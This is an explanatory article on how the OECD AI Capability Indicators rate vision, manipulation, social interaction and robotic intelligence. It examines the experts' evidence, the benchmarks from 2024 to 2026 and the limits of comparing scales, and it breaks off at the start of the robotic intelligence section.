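# How the OECD AI Capability Indicators rate social interaction, vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence

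## How the OECD rates AI and what it found in the four domains

The AI Capability Indicators are nine scales for comparing what artificial intelligence can do with what people can do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published them in June 2025 in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. Each scale covers one domain of ability, such as language or vision, and runs from level 1, which AI mastered long ago, to level 5, at which AI matches every aspect of the human ability. A group of experts placed the best existing AI systems on each scale and rated none above level 3. They rated vision at level 3, and social interaction, manipulation (the handling of physical objects) and robotic intelligence at level 2. Robotic intelligence is the OECD's term for combining perception, movement, reasoning and social skill to carry out tasks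 autonomously.

Those ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024. The experts considered an early preview of o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They left its successor, o3, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to a later edition.

### Who built the scales, and why they start from people

The AI and the Future of Skills project at the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation produced the indicators over five years. According to the OECD, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Some reviewed the whole framework, and others only the scale in their own field.

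The project criticised benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score and compare AI systems, because their scores are hard to interpret. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a post written for the launch, gives the example of o1, which had scored 0.893 on a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. According to the post, nobody really knows whether that score means AI is ready for use throughout the economy, or which human abilities it covers. A scale based on human abilities at least gives a minister or a school board something familiar to compare the result with.

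The OECD also argued that human abilities stay fairly fixed, so a scale based on them should stay useful as AI improves and individual benchmarks go out of date. It wanted a simpler method than the one labour economists usually follow, which is to break occupations into tasks and ask which of them a machine could do. The modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, most of which mix several abilities, so nine capabilities are easier to keep track of. A drawback is that the scales stop at human equivalence. If AI comes to do things that no person can, the present version has no level for it, and the OECD leaves that to a future extension.

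### The rule for assigning a level

Most of the scales combine several dimensions that make a task harder for AI, such as clutter in manipulation or social memory in social interaction. The levels rise in difficulty, and each is meant to differ in kind from the one below. The experts rate a domain at the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably, so an impressive demonstration is not enough. They rated vision at level 3, even though they knew of a few systems with some level 4 abilities, because none of those systems was reliable enough.

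Ideally, every level would have a formal test that both people and machines could take. No such test exists for many abilities, so the OECD uses benchmarks, competitions and analyses of single systems, and asks experts to fill the gaps. Evidence is scarcer at the higher levels. Level 1 covers solved problems, the middle levels often have standard benchmarks, and much of what lies above them rests on expert estimates. The evidence also varies a lot between domains. The vision scale could draw on a sample of 120 working applications, whereas the manipulation scale had few benchmarks to draw on, and none covered the upper levels comprehensively.

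The OECD gives two standards for how much of a level AI must master to earn it. In chapter 1, it requires a system to possess "most aspects" of the capability described at that level. In chapter 2, it writes that AI ranked at a level can simulate all aspects of the capability up to that level, though any specific system may lack some of them. The two standards are just about compatible if "all" refers to the field taken together and "most" to any single system. But the OECD doesn't spell this out, and a rating can depend on which standard is applied.

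In language, for example, the leading systems are large language models, which learn to read and produce language from very large amounts of text. The OECD cites GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Its language scale has six dimensions: meaning, modality (speech or text, understanding or producing), the number of languages, access to knowledge, reasoning, and learning. At level 2 a system writes grammatical sentences and draws on a single body of text. At level 3 it reliably gets the meaning right, draws on many bodies of text, handles most modalities and a variety of languages, and shows some forms of logic and social reasoning. Level 4 adds a proper grasp of context and continuous learning.

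The experts placed large language models on the borderline between levels 2 and 3 for language, the natural benchmark for the other domains. The models were strong in knowledge and range of languages, but they were weak at analytical reasoning, could not learn as they went, and hallucinated, meaning they presented false information as fact. The experts rated them at level 3 because they had most of what that level describes. If the experts had required every aspect of level 3, language would have been rated 2, the same as manipulation.

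### The nine ratings

| Domain | Rating | Systems that illustrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models and other generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | Vision systems of high-end autonomous vehicles |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot AIBO |
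| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners and model checkers |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation |

The lower ratings in this table include both mental and physical abilities. Three of the four domains that involve sensing, moving or dealing with people are rated below language, while vision ties with it. Metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking and to know what one doesn't know) and problem solving need no body, yet both are rated 2, the same as robotic intelligence. The problem-solving rating is for symbolic AI, an older family of programs that work through explicit rules and logic and beat people at narrow jobs such as planning logistics. The launch post put language models at level 1 on the problem-solving scale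 because they hallucinate and break down easily.

Social interaction also fits the body-and-mind interpretation poorly, because a chatbot without a body and a robot with one are at the same level, for different reasons.

The table also leaves out some disagreement within the report. Chapter 1 rates metacognition at level 2, while chapter 3 puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally at "levels 2-3". The creativity rating of 3 is based on AlphaZero's surprising strategies, but chapter 1 calls language models typical level 2 systems. A domain's rating describes the best kind of system in that domain, which may not be the kind most people have used.

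### Limits on comparing one scale with another

A 3 in vision and a 3 in language do not show that AI sees as well as it talks, because no common test or conversion ties level 3 on one scale to level 3 on another. Different people wrote each scale: three for language, three others for vision, fourteen for social interaction, and Elena Messina alone for manipulation. They ordered the levels by difficulty within their own domain.

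The teams that developed the scales can differ widely on hallucination and related abilities. The knowledge team expects AI to overcome hallucination only at level 5, and the language scale also places critical thinking at level 5. The metacognition scale, however, places the critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may have to harmonise these levels in later versions.

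The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. In creativity, a level 4 system matches the general population, and a level 5 system matches "world-class human creators". The top level in manipulation requires matching a skilled human, while the top level in vision requires matching human sight, which most people have. A rating of 3 is therefore one level below an ordinary person in creativity but two levels below in vision.

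The OECD says that the clustering of all nine ratings at 2 and 3 is also partly an artefact of how the scales were built. The lower levels describe steps that AI had already taken, and the upper levels cover what remained, so levels 4 and 5 consist mostly of things that AI could not yet do reliably. This made it likely that the state of the art would be rated near the middle. A team that had divided the solved part of its domain into more levels would have given the same machines a higher rating.

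The ratings still have some value, but a one-level difference between language and manipulation is weak evidence on its own. The written descriptions of what a system can and can't do at each level are far more informative, and so is the evidence behind them.

### Updates since 2025, and the exposure measure

The OECD published the indicators in beta form and planned to update the ratings for the first time at the start of 2026. In the same year, a standing panel of experts, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, would begin answering monthly surveys about AI's capabilities, and a workshop would identify the levels that most needed new tests or competitions. Development of those tests would begin in 2027.

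Little of this is visible so far. After the June release, the OECD published a technical report that documented its methods, responded to early feedback and added a draft scale for consciousness. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which was attracting comments by February 2026, named keeping the indicators up to date as one of two priorities for the year. Yet in June 2026 the project's web page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, didn't mention revised ratings, an expert panel or new tests. In September the French parliamentarian Marietta Karamanli (2026) still described the indicators as "currently published in beta form" in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. The OECD may well be working on an update, but the ratings of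 November 2024 appear to be the only ones it has issued.

The OECD's other priority for 2026 is to link the indicators to jobs. In May it published its AI exposure measure, which compares the capabilities an occupation requires with those AI has across all nine domains. The resulting figure is called the AI Capability Gap index. A low value means that AI is close to what the job demands, so the job is more exposed.

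The OECD had outlined the idea in 2025, using teachers as an example. It tentatively judged that adapting lessons to the needs of different pupils requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI is rated 3 in language, 2 in social interaction and 2 in problem solving, so it falls short by two, three and two levels respectively.

The 2026 measure covers roughly 900 occupations. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reported that office and administrative support has the smallest gap of any major group, at 0.8, followed by production work at 2.0. Community and social service occupations have the largest, at 6.4. The OECD does not offer these figures as a forecast of job losses, because costs, regulation and social choices will affect what employers do, as Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and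 job capabilities* also stressed.

In its summary, the OECD refers only to "current AI systems" and doesn't specify which capability levels the exposure index uses. They are presumably the November 2024 levels, since no later ratings have been published. That would matter because, by the OECD's own analysis, a one-level advance in cognitive capabilities would extend exposure well beyond clerical work, to computing, finance and parts of management. If AI has gained that level since 2024, the index already understates how exposed those jobs are.

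On any one scale, an occupation can require at most three levels more than AI rated 2 has reached, so a gap of 6.4 presumably combines shortfalls from several scales. Combining them treats levels of manipulation and language as if they were in the same unit, but the scales were never calibrated for that.

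## Vision: a sample of applications and judgements of component abilities

Vision is the only one of the four domains that the OECD's experts gave the same rating as language, and its rating is based on the broadest evidence. Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead developed the scale, which covers computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. The scale mainly rates systems on the variety of scenes and objects they can interpret and on how well they cope when conditions such as lighting change. It gives less weight to the number of different tasks a system performs and its ability to learn from feedback.

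### The five levels

A barcode scanner is a typical level 1 system. It does one task almost perfectly as long as nothing around it changes. The OECD puts most industrial vision at this level, including postcode readers and the cameras that inspect goods on a production line. A level 2 system can handle some change in lighting, camera position and the speed of the objects in view. It still does one specialised job, such as detecting faces for a security system or keeping a car in its lane, in conditions that engineers have arranged.

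Level 3 systems handle several kinds of image, more than one subtask, and variations that their designers knew about. The example is the vision system of a high-end autonomous vehicle, which tracks pedestrians and other vehicles while monitoring the road and the weather. It would perform poorly on anything outside driving.

For level 4, the OECD imagines a robot helping in a kitchen. The robot has to recognise an object's shape, locate the object, work out where to grip it, follow its motion and judge the quality of the result, with each step depending on the one before. A level 4 system also copes with large changes in lighting and appearance, tells very similar objects apart, and improves through feedback. It comes close to human performance in the tasks it does, but it can't do everything a person can. Level 5 covers the full range of human vision, including dealing with the unexpected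 and learning new objects.

Some applications appear at more than one level. Face recognition is at levels 2 and 3, and driving is at levels 2, 3 and 5, depending on whether the car follows a lane, navigates or deals with dynamic traffic. The level depends on how much the scene can vary before the system fails, and two competent graders could easily disagree about that.

### Why 120 mostly level 2 applications led to a 3

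Fisher, Cohn and Lochhead picked 120 computer vision applications from their database of more than 600, favouring those that did their task fairly robustly, and compared them with the scale. Half were at level 2, a substantial number were at levels 1 and 3, three were at level 4, and none was at level 5.

With 60 of the 120 applications at level 2 and three at level 4, 57 remain for levels 1 and 3. If those were split evenly, the average level would be 2.05. If ten were at level 1 and 47 at level 3, the average would be 2.4. The median would be level 2 in both cases. So if the rating described typical computer vision, vision would get a 2, the same as manipulation. It gets a 3 because the OECD rates every domain by its best reliable systems.

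The three applications at level 4 did not justify a rating of 4 because, according to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, they were not reliable enough. They make up only 2.5% of the sample, but one reliable level 4 system would have been enough. The reliability problem is a little awkward, because the sample was chosen for robust performance. The most likely explanation is that an application can be robust at its own task without being robust at most of what level 4 describes.

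A sample can also easily miss the best system in a field. The 120 applications were at most a fifth of the database. If the database had contained exactly one reliable level 4 application, a random sample of that size would have missed it about four times in five. If it had contained five, the sample would have missed them all about a third of the time. The selection wasn't random. It favoured robust applications, which should have improved the odds, but by an unknown amount.

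That preference could have pushed the results in either direction. Leaving out applications that work badly makes the field look better than it is. But the applications that work best tend to be narrow, because a system with a single task and a fixed scene has little that can go wrong, and narrow applications belong at levels 1 and 2. CVonline's *Applications*, an online catalogue of uses for computer vision, includes crop row detection, corn ear inspection and rice grain classification among its farming entries. A sample of such applications shows what people have built and found useful, but it may be weak evidence of how general a vision system could be.

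### The 32 component abilities

The second body of evidence, which partly addresses this worry, consists of judgements of how well AI performs 32 component abilities of vision. These include detecting and locating objects, describing their properties, analysing motion and geometry, and learning from what a system sees. A third of the abilities (ten or eleven) were rated at level 2. Again, a substantial number were at levels 1 and 3. A few were at level 4 or below level 1, the latter presumably meaning that AI had no dependable version of the ability even in controlled conditions.

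The judgements came from the authors' reading of the literature, a survey of computer scientists, and the answers of ChatGPT 4o. ChatGPT's answers are the weakest source. The model was trained on text, so its answers probably repeat much of what was already found in the literature. It's also doubtful that such models can identify which visual tasks are hard.

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked models to predict their accuracy on different kinds of visual task before attempting any. Across 26 openly available models, the predictions identified the harder of two kinds of task in 52% of cases, about the rate expected by chance, and more accurate models predicted no better. The average accuracy of the other models identified the harder kind in 94% of cases, because the same tasks are mostly hard for all models. A model could have predicted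 well without self-knowledge if it knew which tasks are hard for AI in general, which is roughly what the OECD asked ChatGPT to judge. GPT-4o wasn't among the models tested, and a question about the state of the field differs from a question about oneself, but there is little reason to give its answers much weight.

According to the OECD, the sample of applications and the judgements of component abilities both point to level 3 as the highest level with robust systems. This agreement makes it less likely that the result is due to the choice of applications. The component abilities did not come out well ahead of the applications, as they should have if companies built simple vision systems only because simple ones sell.

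But the results for the applications and the component abilities are not independent. The same three people wrote the scale and collected all the evidence, and the component abilities underlie the applications, so a weakness in motion analysis, for example, would lower both sets of results. Agreement between them also can't show that the boundary between levels 3 and 4 is in the right place, because they would agree just as well if it were too high.

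### Variety and changing conditions in 2026

According to the OECD, vision systems remained below level 4 in 2024 because they couldn't cope with large variations in lighting and objects or improve through their own feedback. Since then, multimodal models, which are large language models that take images as well as text, have taken on many of the jobs that used to need separate systems. A sample of specialised applications would barely reflect this change.

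*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent counterpart to the 32 component abilities. It tested six general-purpose systems on 34 visual capabilities, using 55 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the strongest overall. Human scores were available for 16 of the capabilities, and Astra matched or beat the human score on five of them. The table gives Astra's results on ten of the 16. Each row uses its own measure, so scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

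| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Finding a described object in a flat image | 93.1 | 96.2 |
| Reasoning in three dimensions and across views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Reasoning about driving scenes | 80.8 | 88.1 |
| Recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
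| Finding a described object in three dimensions | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

In breadth, this is much closer to level 4 than to level 3. A single model reads documents, interprets X-rays and detects objects, and it scored 89.1 on object detection, against 78.4 for a model built for that task. Astra can also chain tasks. When given tools, it counts better by first pointing to each object and then adding them up.

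But Rasheed and colleagues found that general-purpose models are better at understanding what is in a scene than at measuring it. Astra's error in reconstructing a scene in three dimensions from several views was 2.3 times that of a specialised model. This matters for the kitchen robot, because a robot that recognises a cup but misjudges where the handle is won't pick it up. The pathology result is worse, because Astra could often find and outline a cell nucleus but not identify its type, and the OECD lists microscopy among the image types for level 4 and even for level 3.

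Lighting now seems a smaller problem than the OECD's description implies. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) distorted images from existing benchmarks in 133 ways and tested small and medium-sized open models on them. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of visual understanding, severe darkening lowered scores by an average of only 1.6 percentage points. A mild blur like that of patterned glass lowered them by 8.1 points, although to a person the blurred image looks far less damaged than the darkened one. Turning the image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 distortions at their most severe settings.

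Accuracy fell most when distortions warped or resampled the image. One of the models, Molmo2-8B, answered 88.4% of the questions correctly with clean images and 40.0% with no image at all. Under the worst distortion it answered 54.5% correctly, so it lost about 70% of the accuracy it gained from seeing the image. Saxena and colleagues didn't test the strongest commercial models, which may well be more robust. But their results suggest that "variation" is too broad a term for the barrier, since one kind of variation can barely affect a system while another greatly reduces its accuracy.

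The best models do much worse on some tests made up of questions that people find easy. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,876 questions and kept only those that three people had independently answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models, at 65.6%, but reached only 27.5% on counting. Even these scores are generous, because a model got credit for a question if any one of three attempts was right. For a rating that depends on reliability, the share of questions answered correctly on all three attempts would be more relevant, and it can't be higher than the reported score.

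But Su and colleagues had also removed the questions that models already answered well, so 65.6% is not the share of everyday visual tasks that Astra can do. The choice of questions matters a lot, as the counting scores show. The same model scored 82.7 in the tests by Rasheed and colleagues and 27.5 in those by Su and colleagues. Both results are informative, but neither would be enough to assign an OECD level without some agreement about which questions a vision system ought to be able to answer.

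The largest gap between people and machines appeared in tasks that require looking at a picture again and again. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks such as tracing a tangled rope through all its crossings and counting the patches of cloth that matched a template. Three people averaged 96.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 items (10.6%), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, but often failed to notice when those programs had gone wrong. The test is small, and it predates GPT-6 Astra. That model's largest gains included spatial reasoning, so the gap may have narrowed since July 2026.

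### Learning from feedback

The OECD is somewhat inconsistent about the kind of feedback level 4 involves. In the full scale, a level 4 system can improve through its own assessment or outside feedback, and self-feedback alone appears only at level 5. In the OECD's shorter commentary, self-feedback separates level 4 from existing systems. The difference matters because models use outside help much better than their own judgement.

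*Visual Self-Refine* (2026) gives an example involving GPT-4o, the same model that the OECD consulted. Asked to extract the data from a chart, GPT-4o made errors and couldn't find them when it checked its own work. It spotted them readily once the researchers gave it visual feedback on what it had read. This is improvement through feedback in a narrow sense, since it happened within a single task and the researchers supplied the feedback.

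Kim and Moon showed models a record of their earlier answers, marked right or wrong, and asked again how well they would do on each kind of task. The models mostly repeated how often they had been right. Models trained to predict their own accuracy learned their general level but not their particular weak points. On kinds of task they hadn't met in training, they picked the harder of two in only 48% to 68% of cases. Even a model that predicted its overall accuracy well could be badly wrong about particular kinds of task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average accuracy of 86% and achieved 87%, but it predicted that it would do worst at finding small details in high-resolution images, where it scored 94%.

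Encouragingly, after a model had answered a few questions of a given kind, the probability it assigned to its own answers gave some indication of its particular weaknesses, even though its stated predictions did not. This signal could help models assess themselves, but it was modest and they didn't yet use it. None of these experiments produced a system that keeps getting better at seeing as it works, which the OECD considers necessary for top-level performance. The breadth of a model like GPT-6 Astra makes a 4 arguable if the OECD requires only "most aspects" of level 4, but vision stays at 3 if it also requires feedback and reliability in tasks that any adult finds easy.

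## Manipulation: benchmark tasks for robot arms and hands

Elena Messina had eleven benchmark tasks to examine for the manipulation scale, compared with 120 working applications for the vision scale. The eleven tasks covered some of the lower levels of her scale. Manipulation requires a robot to move its arm, sense what it is holding by touch as well as by sight, and adjust its movements as it goes.

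### The five levels

On Messina's scale, a task's difficulty depends on the basic action (such as grasping, fastening, or turning an object within the hand), the object, the surroundings, and constraints such as a time limit or a narrow gap. A robot's level also depends on generalisation, meaning the range of actions, objects, surroundings and constraints it can handle.

| Level | What the robot can handle | Example tasks |
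|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rigid, simple objects in known places | Moving cereal boxes from pre-taught locations into cases |
| 2 | Low to moderate clutter; objects placed at random within a set area; some pliable materials | Putting toy blocks in a container; moving materials in a controlled factory |
| 3 | Moderate clutter; shiny or slippery surfaces; moderate time limits | Setting a table; handling delicate materials |
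| 4 | Heavy clutter and partly hidden objects; objects that bend or have moving parts; tight time limits | Unloading a dishwasher; assembling objects in changing surroundings |
| 5 | Any surroundings and objects, as well and as fast as a skilled person | Helping someone dress; search and rescue |

At level 1, a robot follows a set path and usually fails if anything is out of place. At level 2, it can find an object that isn't exactly where it was last time, but it has trouble turning the object to a precise angle or sliding it into a tight spot. A level 3 robot picks out the right object among others and can apply force if it has instructions, though it may be slow to reposition something within its hand. At level 4, it adjusts the force on its own, to a moderate degree, and may ask a person to confirm its next action. A level 5 robot also recognises tasks that are beyond it and refuses them.

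The example tasks are easy to misread because the same task can be easy or hard depending on the conditions. Unloading a dishwasher, for example, is a typical level 4 task. But if the plates are always the same and in the same slots, a robot could unload the dishwasher in one kitchen thirty times without a mistake by repeating a fixed path, which is level 1 behaviour. A level 4 robot would also cope with a glass hidden behind a pan, a bendy plastic lid, an unfamiliar rack and a half-open cupboard door.

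More runs in the same kitchen would only give a more precise estimate of how well the robot does there. One run in each of thirty unfamiliar kitchens would be much better evidence of generalisation than thirty runs in one kitchen. It would also be far harder to organise, which is a large part of why manipulation is hard to test.

### Why there were so few benchmark tasks

The OECD doesn't name the eleven tasks in its main report and leaves the technical details to a separate volume. It notes that few physical benchmarks exist for manipulation and that even fewer have leaderboards comparing several systems over time. Because there is no comprehensive benchmark for level 4 or 5, the boundary between levels 3 and 4 rests largely on Messina's judgement.

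*ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of a widely used benchmark to the difficulty of meeting three requirements at once. A good test uses real objects, is open to laboratories everywhere, and gives outsiders reason to trust that every team followed the same rules. Simulations are cheap and easy to check, but simulated objects don't behave quite like real ones. Competitions use real objects in front of judges, but teams have to travel to them, and the conditions are difficult to recreate afterwards. Standard sets of objects can be sent to any laboratory, but others must rely on the team's own account of what happened, and the team may have shown only its best attempt.

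ManipulationNet is an attempt to meet all three requirements. Its organisers distribute standard objects, or designs for printing them, and each team films its robot while connected to a central server. The server registers each trial at the start, so a team can't hide its failures. It also issues a one-time code that must appear in the video, and at random moments requests a digital fingerprint of the current frame, which would expose any later editing. Human judges then score the recording.

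Checking whether a robot put a peg in a hole takes a lot of setup, whereas anyone with the questions and access to a language model can run a language benchmark in an afternoon. This helps explain why the language scale had so much more to draw on than the manipulation scale.

### Scoring a NIST task board

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced its assembly task boards, a set of physical tests, in 2017. Messina helped write the protocol for the first board. The OECD doesn't say in its main report whether the boards are among her eleven tasks, so they are only an example here of how such a test works.

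NIST's *Assembly Performance Metrics and Test Methods* describes four boards. The first involves inserting pegs and electrical connectors, meshing gears and threading nuts. The others involve belts and pulleys, loose cables, and wire harnesses, which are bundles of wires like those inside a car.

The first board holds 20 parts, which the robot removes and then puts back. *Robotic Disassembly/Assembly NIST Task board 1 BENCHMARK* (Kimble, Van Wyk and colleagues) awards two points for removing each part and one for placing it in a tray, for a maximum of 60 points. In assembly, the robot gets one point for bringing each part to the board, three for inserting or threading it, and two for seating it fully, for a maximum of 120.

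The partial points help show which step a robot fails at, but they can also make its performance look better than it is. A robot that inserted every part but seated none would score 80 out of 120, or 67%, without finishing a single part.

NIST's general rules for the boards require the board and parts to be placed in new random positions for every trial. The robot must work alone, and a trial is void if a person intervenes. The board must stay loose on the table, so a robot that knocks it out of place has to adjust to the new position. NIST recommends at least 30 trials, and the score sheet for the first board specifies 32.

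Even if a robot inserts a part successfully in all 32 trials, the record supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that it succeeds at least 91% of the time. If the trials are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the probability of 32 successes in a row is *p*³², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.91. Supporting a claim of 99% would take about 300 successes without a failure. For a record of *m* successes in *n* trials, the same method finds the success rate at which the probability of fewer than *m* successes equals the chosen confidence level.

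Success on single parts is also a poor predictor of success on the whole board. If its failures were independent, a robot that installed each part correctly 95% of the time would complete all 20 in only 36% of attempts. Household jobs such as emptying a dishwasher likewise consist of many small steps that all have to go right.

A board score does not correspond to a single level on the OECD's scale either, because the test conditions can vary. *Performance measures to benchmark the grasping, manipulation, and assembly of deformable objects* (Kimble, Albrecht and colleagues, 2022) allows fixed or random positions, depending on what the robot can manage. Random positions within a set area resemble level 2. Fixed positions are closer to level 1, although some insertions require precision that would be difficult for a level 2 robot. NIST acknowledges that no single board can fully represent a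 system's performance.

Both people and machines can attempt the board tasks, as the OECD wanted for all its scales. Kimble and colleagues had three people from the project assemble the cable board ten times each, and the average time was 78 seconds. The three aren't a representative sample, but their average was fairly close to the 87 seconds that the researchers had calculated from published tables of assembly times, so it's probably a reasonable target for a robot.

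### Why the rating is 2

According to the OECD, a typical state-of-the-art manipulation system is a robot arm in a highly controlled factory. Such arms are good at specific, well-defined tasks, including many pick-and-place tasks. They have difficulty with fragile or irregular objects in unstructured spaces, and with objects whose shape or position varies a lot. A level 3 robot would handle objects of different shapes, sizes and weights in moderately cluttered and changing surroundings.

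The OECD's factory arm is a slightly odd example of level 2, because "highly controlled" sounds more like level 1. An arm that just repeats a taught movement belongs at level 1, however fast and precise it is. The example fits level 2 only if the arm can also find objects placed randomly within some area and handle a variety of shapes. Many factory robots don't do this, but the rating depends on the best reliable systems.

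The OECD points out that a low rating is also compatible with a large effect on jobs, because factories can standardise both the objects and the surroundings. More than 4.3 million industrial robots are at work worldwide, according to International Federation of Robotics figures that Chen and colleagues cite. Few households would accept having their belongings arranged to suit a robot. Service robots, which work outside factories, mostly do jobs such as delivery and transport that involve little difficult handling.

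### Contact, touch and scarce data

The OECD lists limited dexterity, poor adaptability and weak real-time decision-making as the remaining obstacles. This list describes what robots do badly but does not explain why handling objects has proved so hard.

Contact between a gripper and an object is hard to simulate because the result depends on friction, stiffness and small errors in position that are difficult to measure or predict. Simulators simplify these interactions, and their simulated sensors lack the noise and drift of real ones. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that strong results in simulation often overstate how reliably a robot will work in the real world.

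Objects that bend are also difficult, because their shape changes as the robot handles them. In competitions that used versions of the NIST boards, Kimble and colleagues found that teams often settled for partial points on belts and cables or didn't attempt them. Some of the teams that did try began by pulling the part taut. Robots with two arms held one end of a USB cable against the table and pulled the other end upwards until they measured a certain force. The cable was then straight, so the position of its whole length was known. Robots with one arm hooked the belt over a pulley and pulled. If they reached the expected position without meeting resistance, the belt had come off.

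These solutions show how much information touch can provide when a camera isn't enough. But they work by making a flexible object behave like a rigid one, and a robot can't do that to a heap of laundry by stretching it straight.

Robotics researchers often cite scarce data as another cause. Developers trained language models on an enormous amount of text that people had already written for other reasons, but there is no comparable record of how hard people press or how their fingers move when a glass begins to slip. Robot developers have to collect much of this data themselves, often by having people steer robots through a task, or else generate it in simulation. Simulation is cheaper, but it is least accurate about contact, which is what robots most need to practice.

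Even pictures of the objects take a lot of work to collect. NIST built a rig with cameras at five heights, from 0 to 90 degrees, around a platform that turns in five-degree steps, giving at least 360 views of an object per full turn. That may be enough for a gear, but a cable can lie in many shapes and cover parts of itself. Kimble and colleagues noted that a collection of object scans widely used in robotics did not include flexible objects in multiple shapes. They planned to add such scans, along with video of people and robots handling the materials.

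### Robots and tests since 2025

The most direct attempt to overcome these limits is the robot foundation model, a large model trained on many tasks, and often on several kinds of robot, so that it can control a robot in situations it wasn't specifically programmed for. Physical Intelligence, an American company, tested one in *π0.5* (2025). Robots running the model tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in its training data, though they didn't always succeed.

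Thirty runs in one kitchen can't provide this kind of evidence. The robots had to find and move unfamiliar objects in rooms that nobody had arranged for them, which matches much of what level 3 describes about clutter and variety. The evidence is weaker for the other parts of level 3. Tidying doesn't require much controlled force or careful reorientation, and a robot that sometimes fails at it doesn't meet the OECD's standard of robust and reliable performance.

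In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported 96% success under easier conditions, in a proof of concept where a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. The OECD lists material handling in controlled factories as typical of level 2, so the task doesn't point to a higher level. The robot may also have met some of level 3 if the parts were irregular or it kept pace with the line. But 96% is less impressive on a production line than in a laboratory. If the figure counts individual parts, a robot handling 60 an hour would fail more than twice an hour.

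The home tests showed variety but not great reliability, while Google DeepMind reported fairly high reliability on one kind of factory job. A rating of 3 would require robots that perform dependably across the range of objects and surroundings that level 3 describes. These results suggest that the field is closer to level 3 than it was in 2024 but has not reached it.

The new benchmarks could make this easier to judge. ManipulationNet's grasping test uses scenes of five household objects that are spread out, close together or stacked, which fits the clutter in level 3 well. Its peg test uses five shapes and four clearances, from 3 mm down to 0.02 mm, in a transparent board that is hard for cameras to see. Other tasks involve routing cables and following instructions in everyday language to arrange blocks or tabletop objects. So far, Chen and colleagues have published only preliminary baseline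 results, using a separate method for each task. Even a high score from a method built for one task would be weak evidence of level 3, which depends on one system coping with variety.

*A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* (Liconti, Zhou and colleagues) presents POMDAR, a set of 18 tasks for humanlike robot hands. Twelve involve moving an object within the hand, such as working scissors or chopsticks, and six involve grasping. Six people did all the tasks to provide a human baseline. The score for each task is 0.8 times the share completed correctly plus 0.2 times the robot's speed relative to that baseline. A hand that completed a task perfectly but took ten times as long as a person would still score 0.82, so a high score doesn't show that a hand works at human speed, which level 5 requires.

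POMDAR also doesn't yet measure autonomous AI. In the published experiments, a person wearing motion-capture gloves controlled the robot hand, so the results don't show that an AI system meets any part of level 3. They do show how the hand's design affects its performance. Liconti and colleagues tested four versions of one hand, with 5 to 16 independently movable joints, in about 25 hours of trials. Adding a third finger improved grasping a lot, but going from three fingers to five helped little unless the fingers could also move sideways. Some tasks, such as using chopsticks, were possible only with certain versions.

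The hardest tasks involved turning an object continuously while keeping it suspended, and the operator couldn't do them reliably even with the full hand. The gloves and control software may be partly responsible, since the operator did worse on two tasks when a headset's cameras tracked the fingers instead, because the thumb often hid them. But a person controlled the hand throughout, so better AI may not be enough for some of what level 5 describes without better hands.

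## Robotic intelligence and social interaction: expert judgement and example systems

Messina had eleven benchmark tasks for manipulation, but few benchmarks covered robotic intelligence or social interaction. The scales for those two subjects therefore rely mainly on researchers' judgement and on examples of existing systems.

One reliable system is enough to show that AI has reached a level. But the rating of 2 in both domains also implies that no system reliably does what level 3 describes. Examples of level 2 systems can't show this, however many there are, so the rating also depends on the judgement of someone who knows the field well enough to say that nothing better exists.

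Experts are fairly well placed to judge what robots can do, because they know which ones work only in staged demonstrations and they hear about unpublished failures. But their judgement doesn't come with an error rate, and it is hard to repeat a workshop a year later and measure what has changed.

Experts also misjudge what is hard for robots. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the designer of a set of challenges for humanoids. He had expected that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Robots trained on demonstrations did both with cameras alone, and he admitted he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible. He was forecasting, though, whereas the OECD asked its experts about existing systems, which is easier.

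### The robotic intelligence scale

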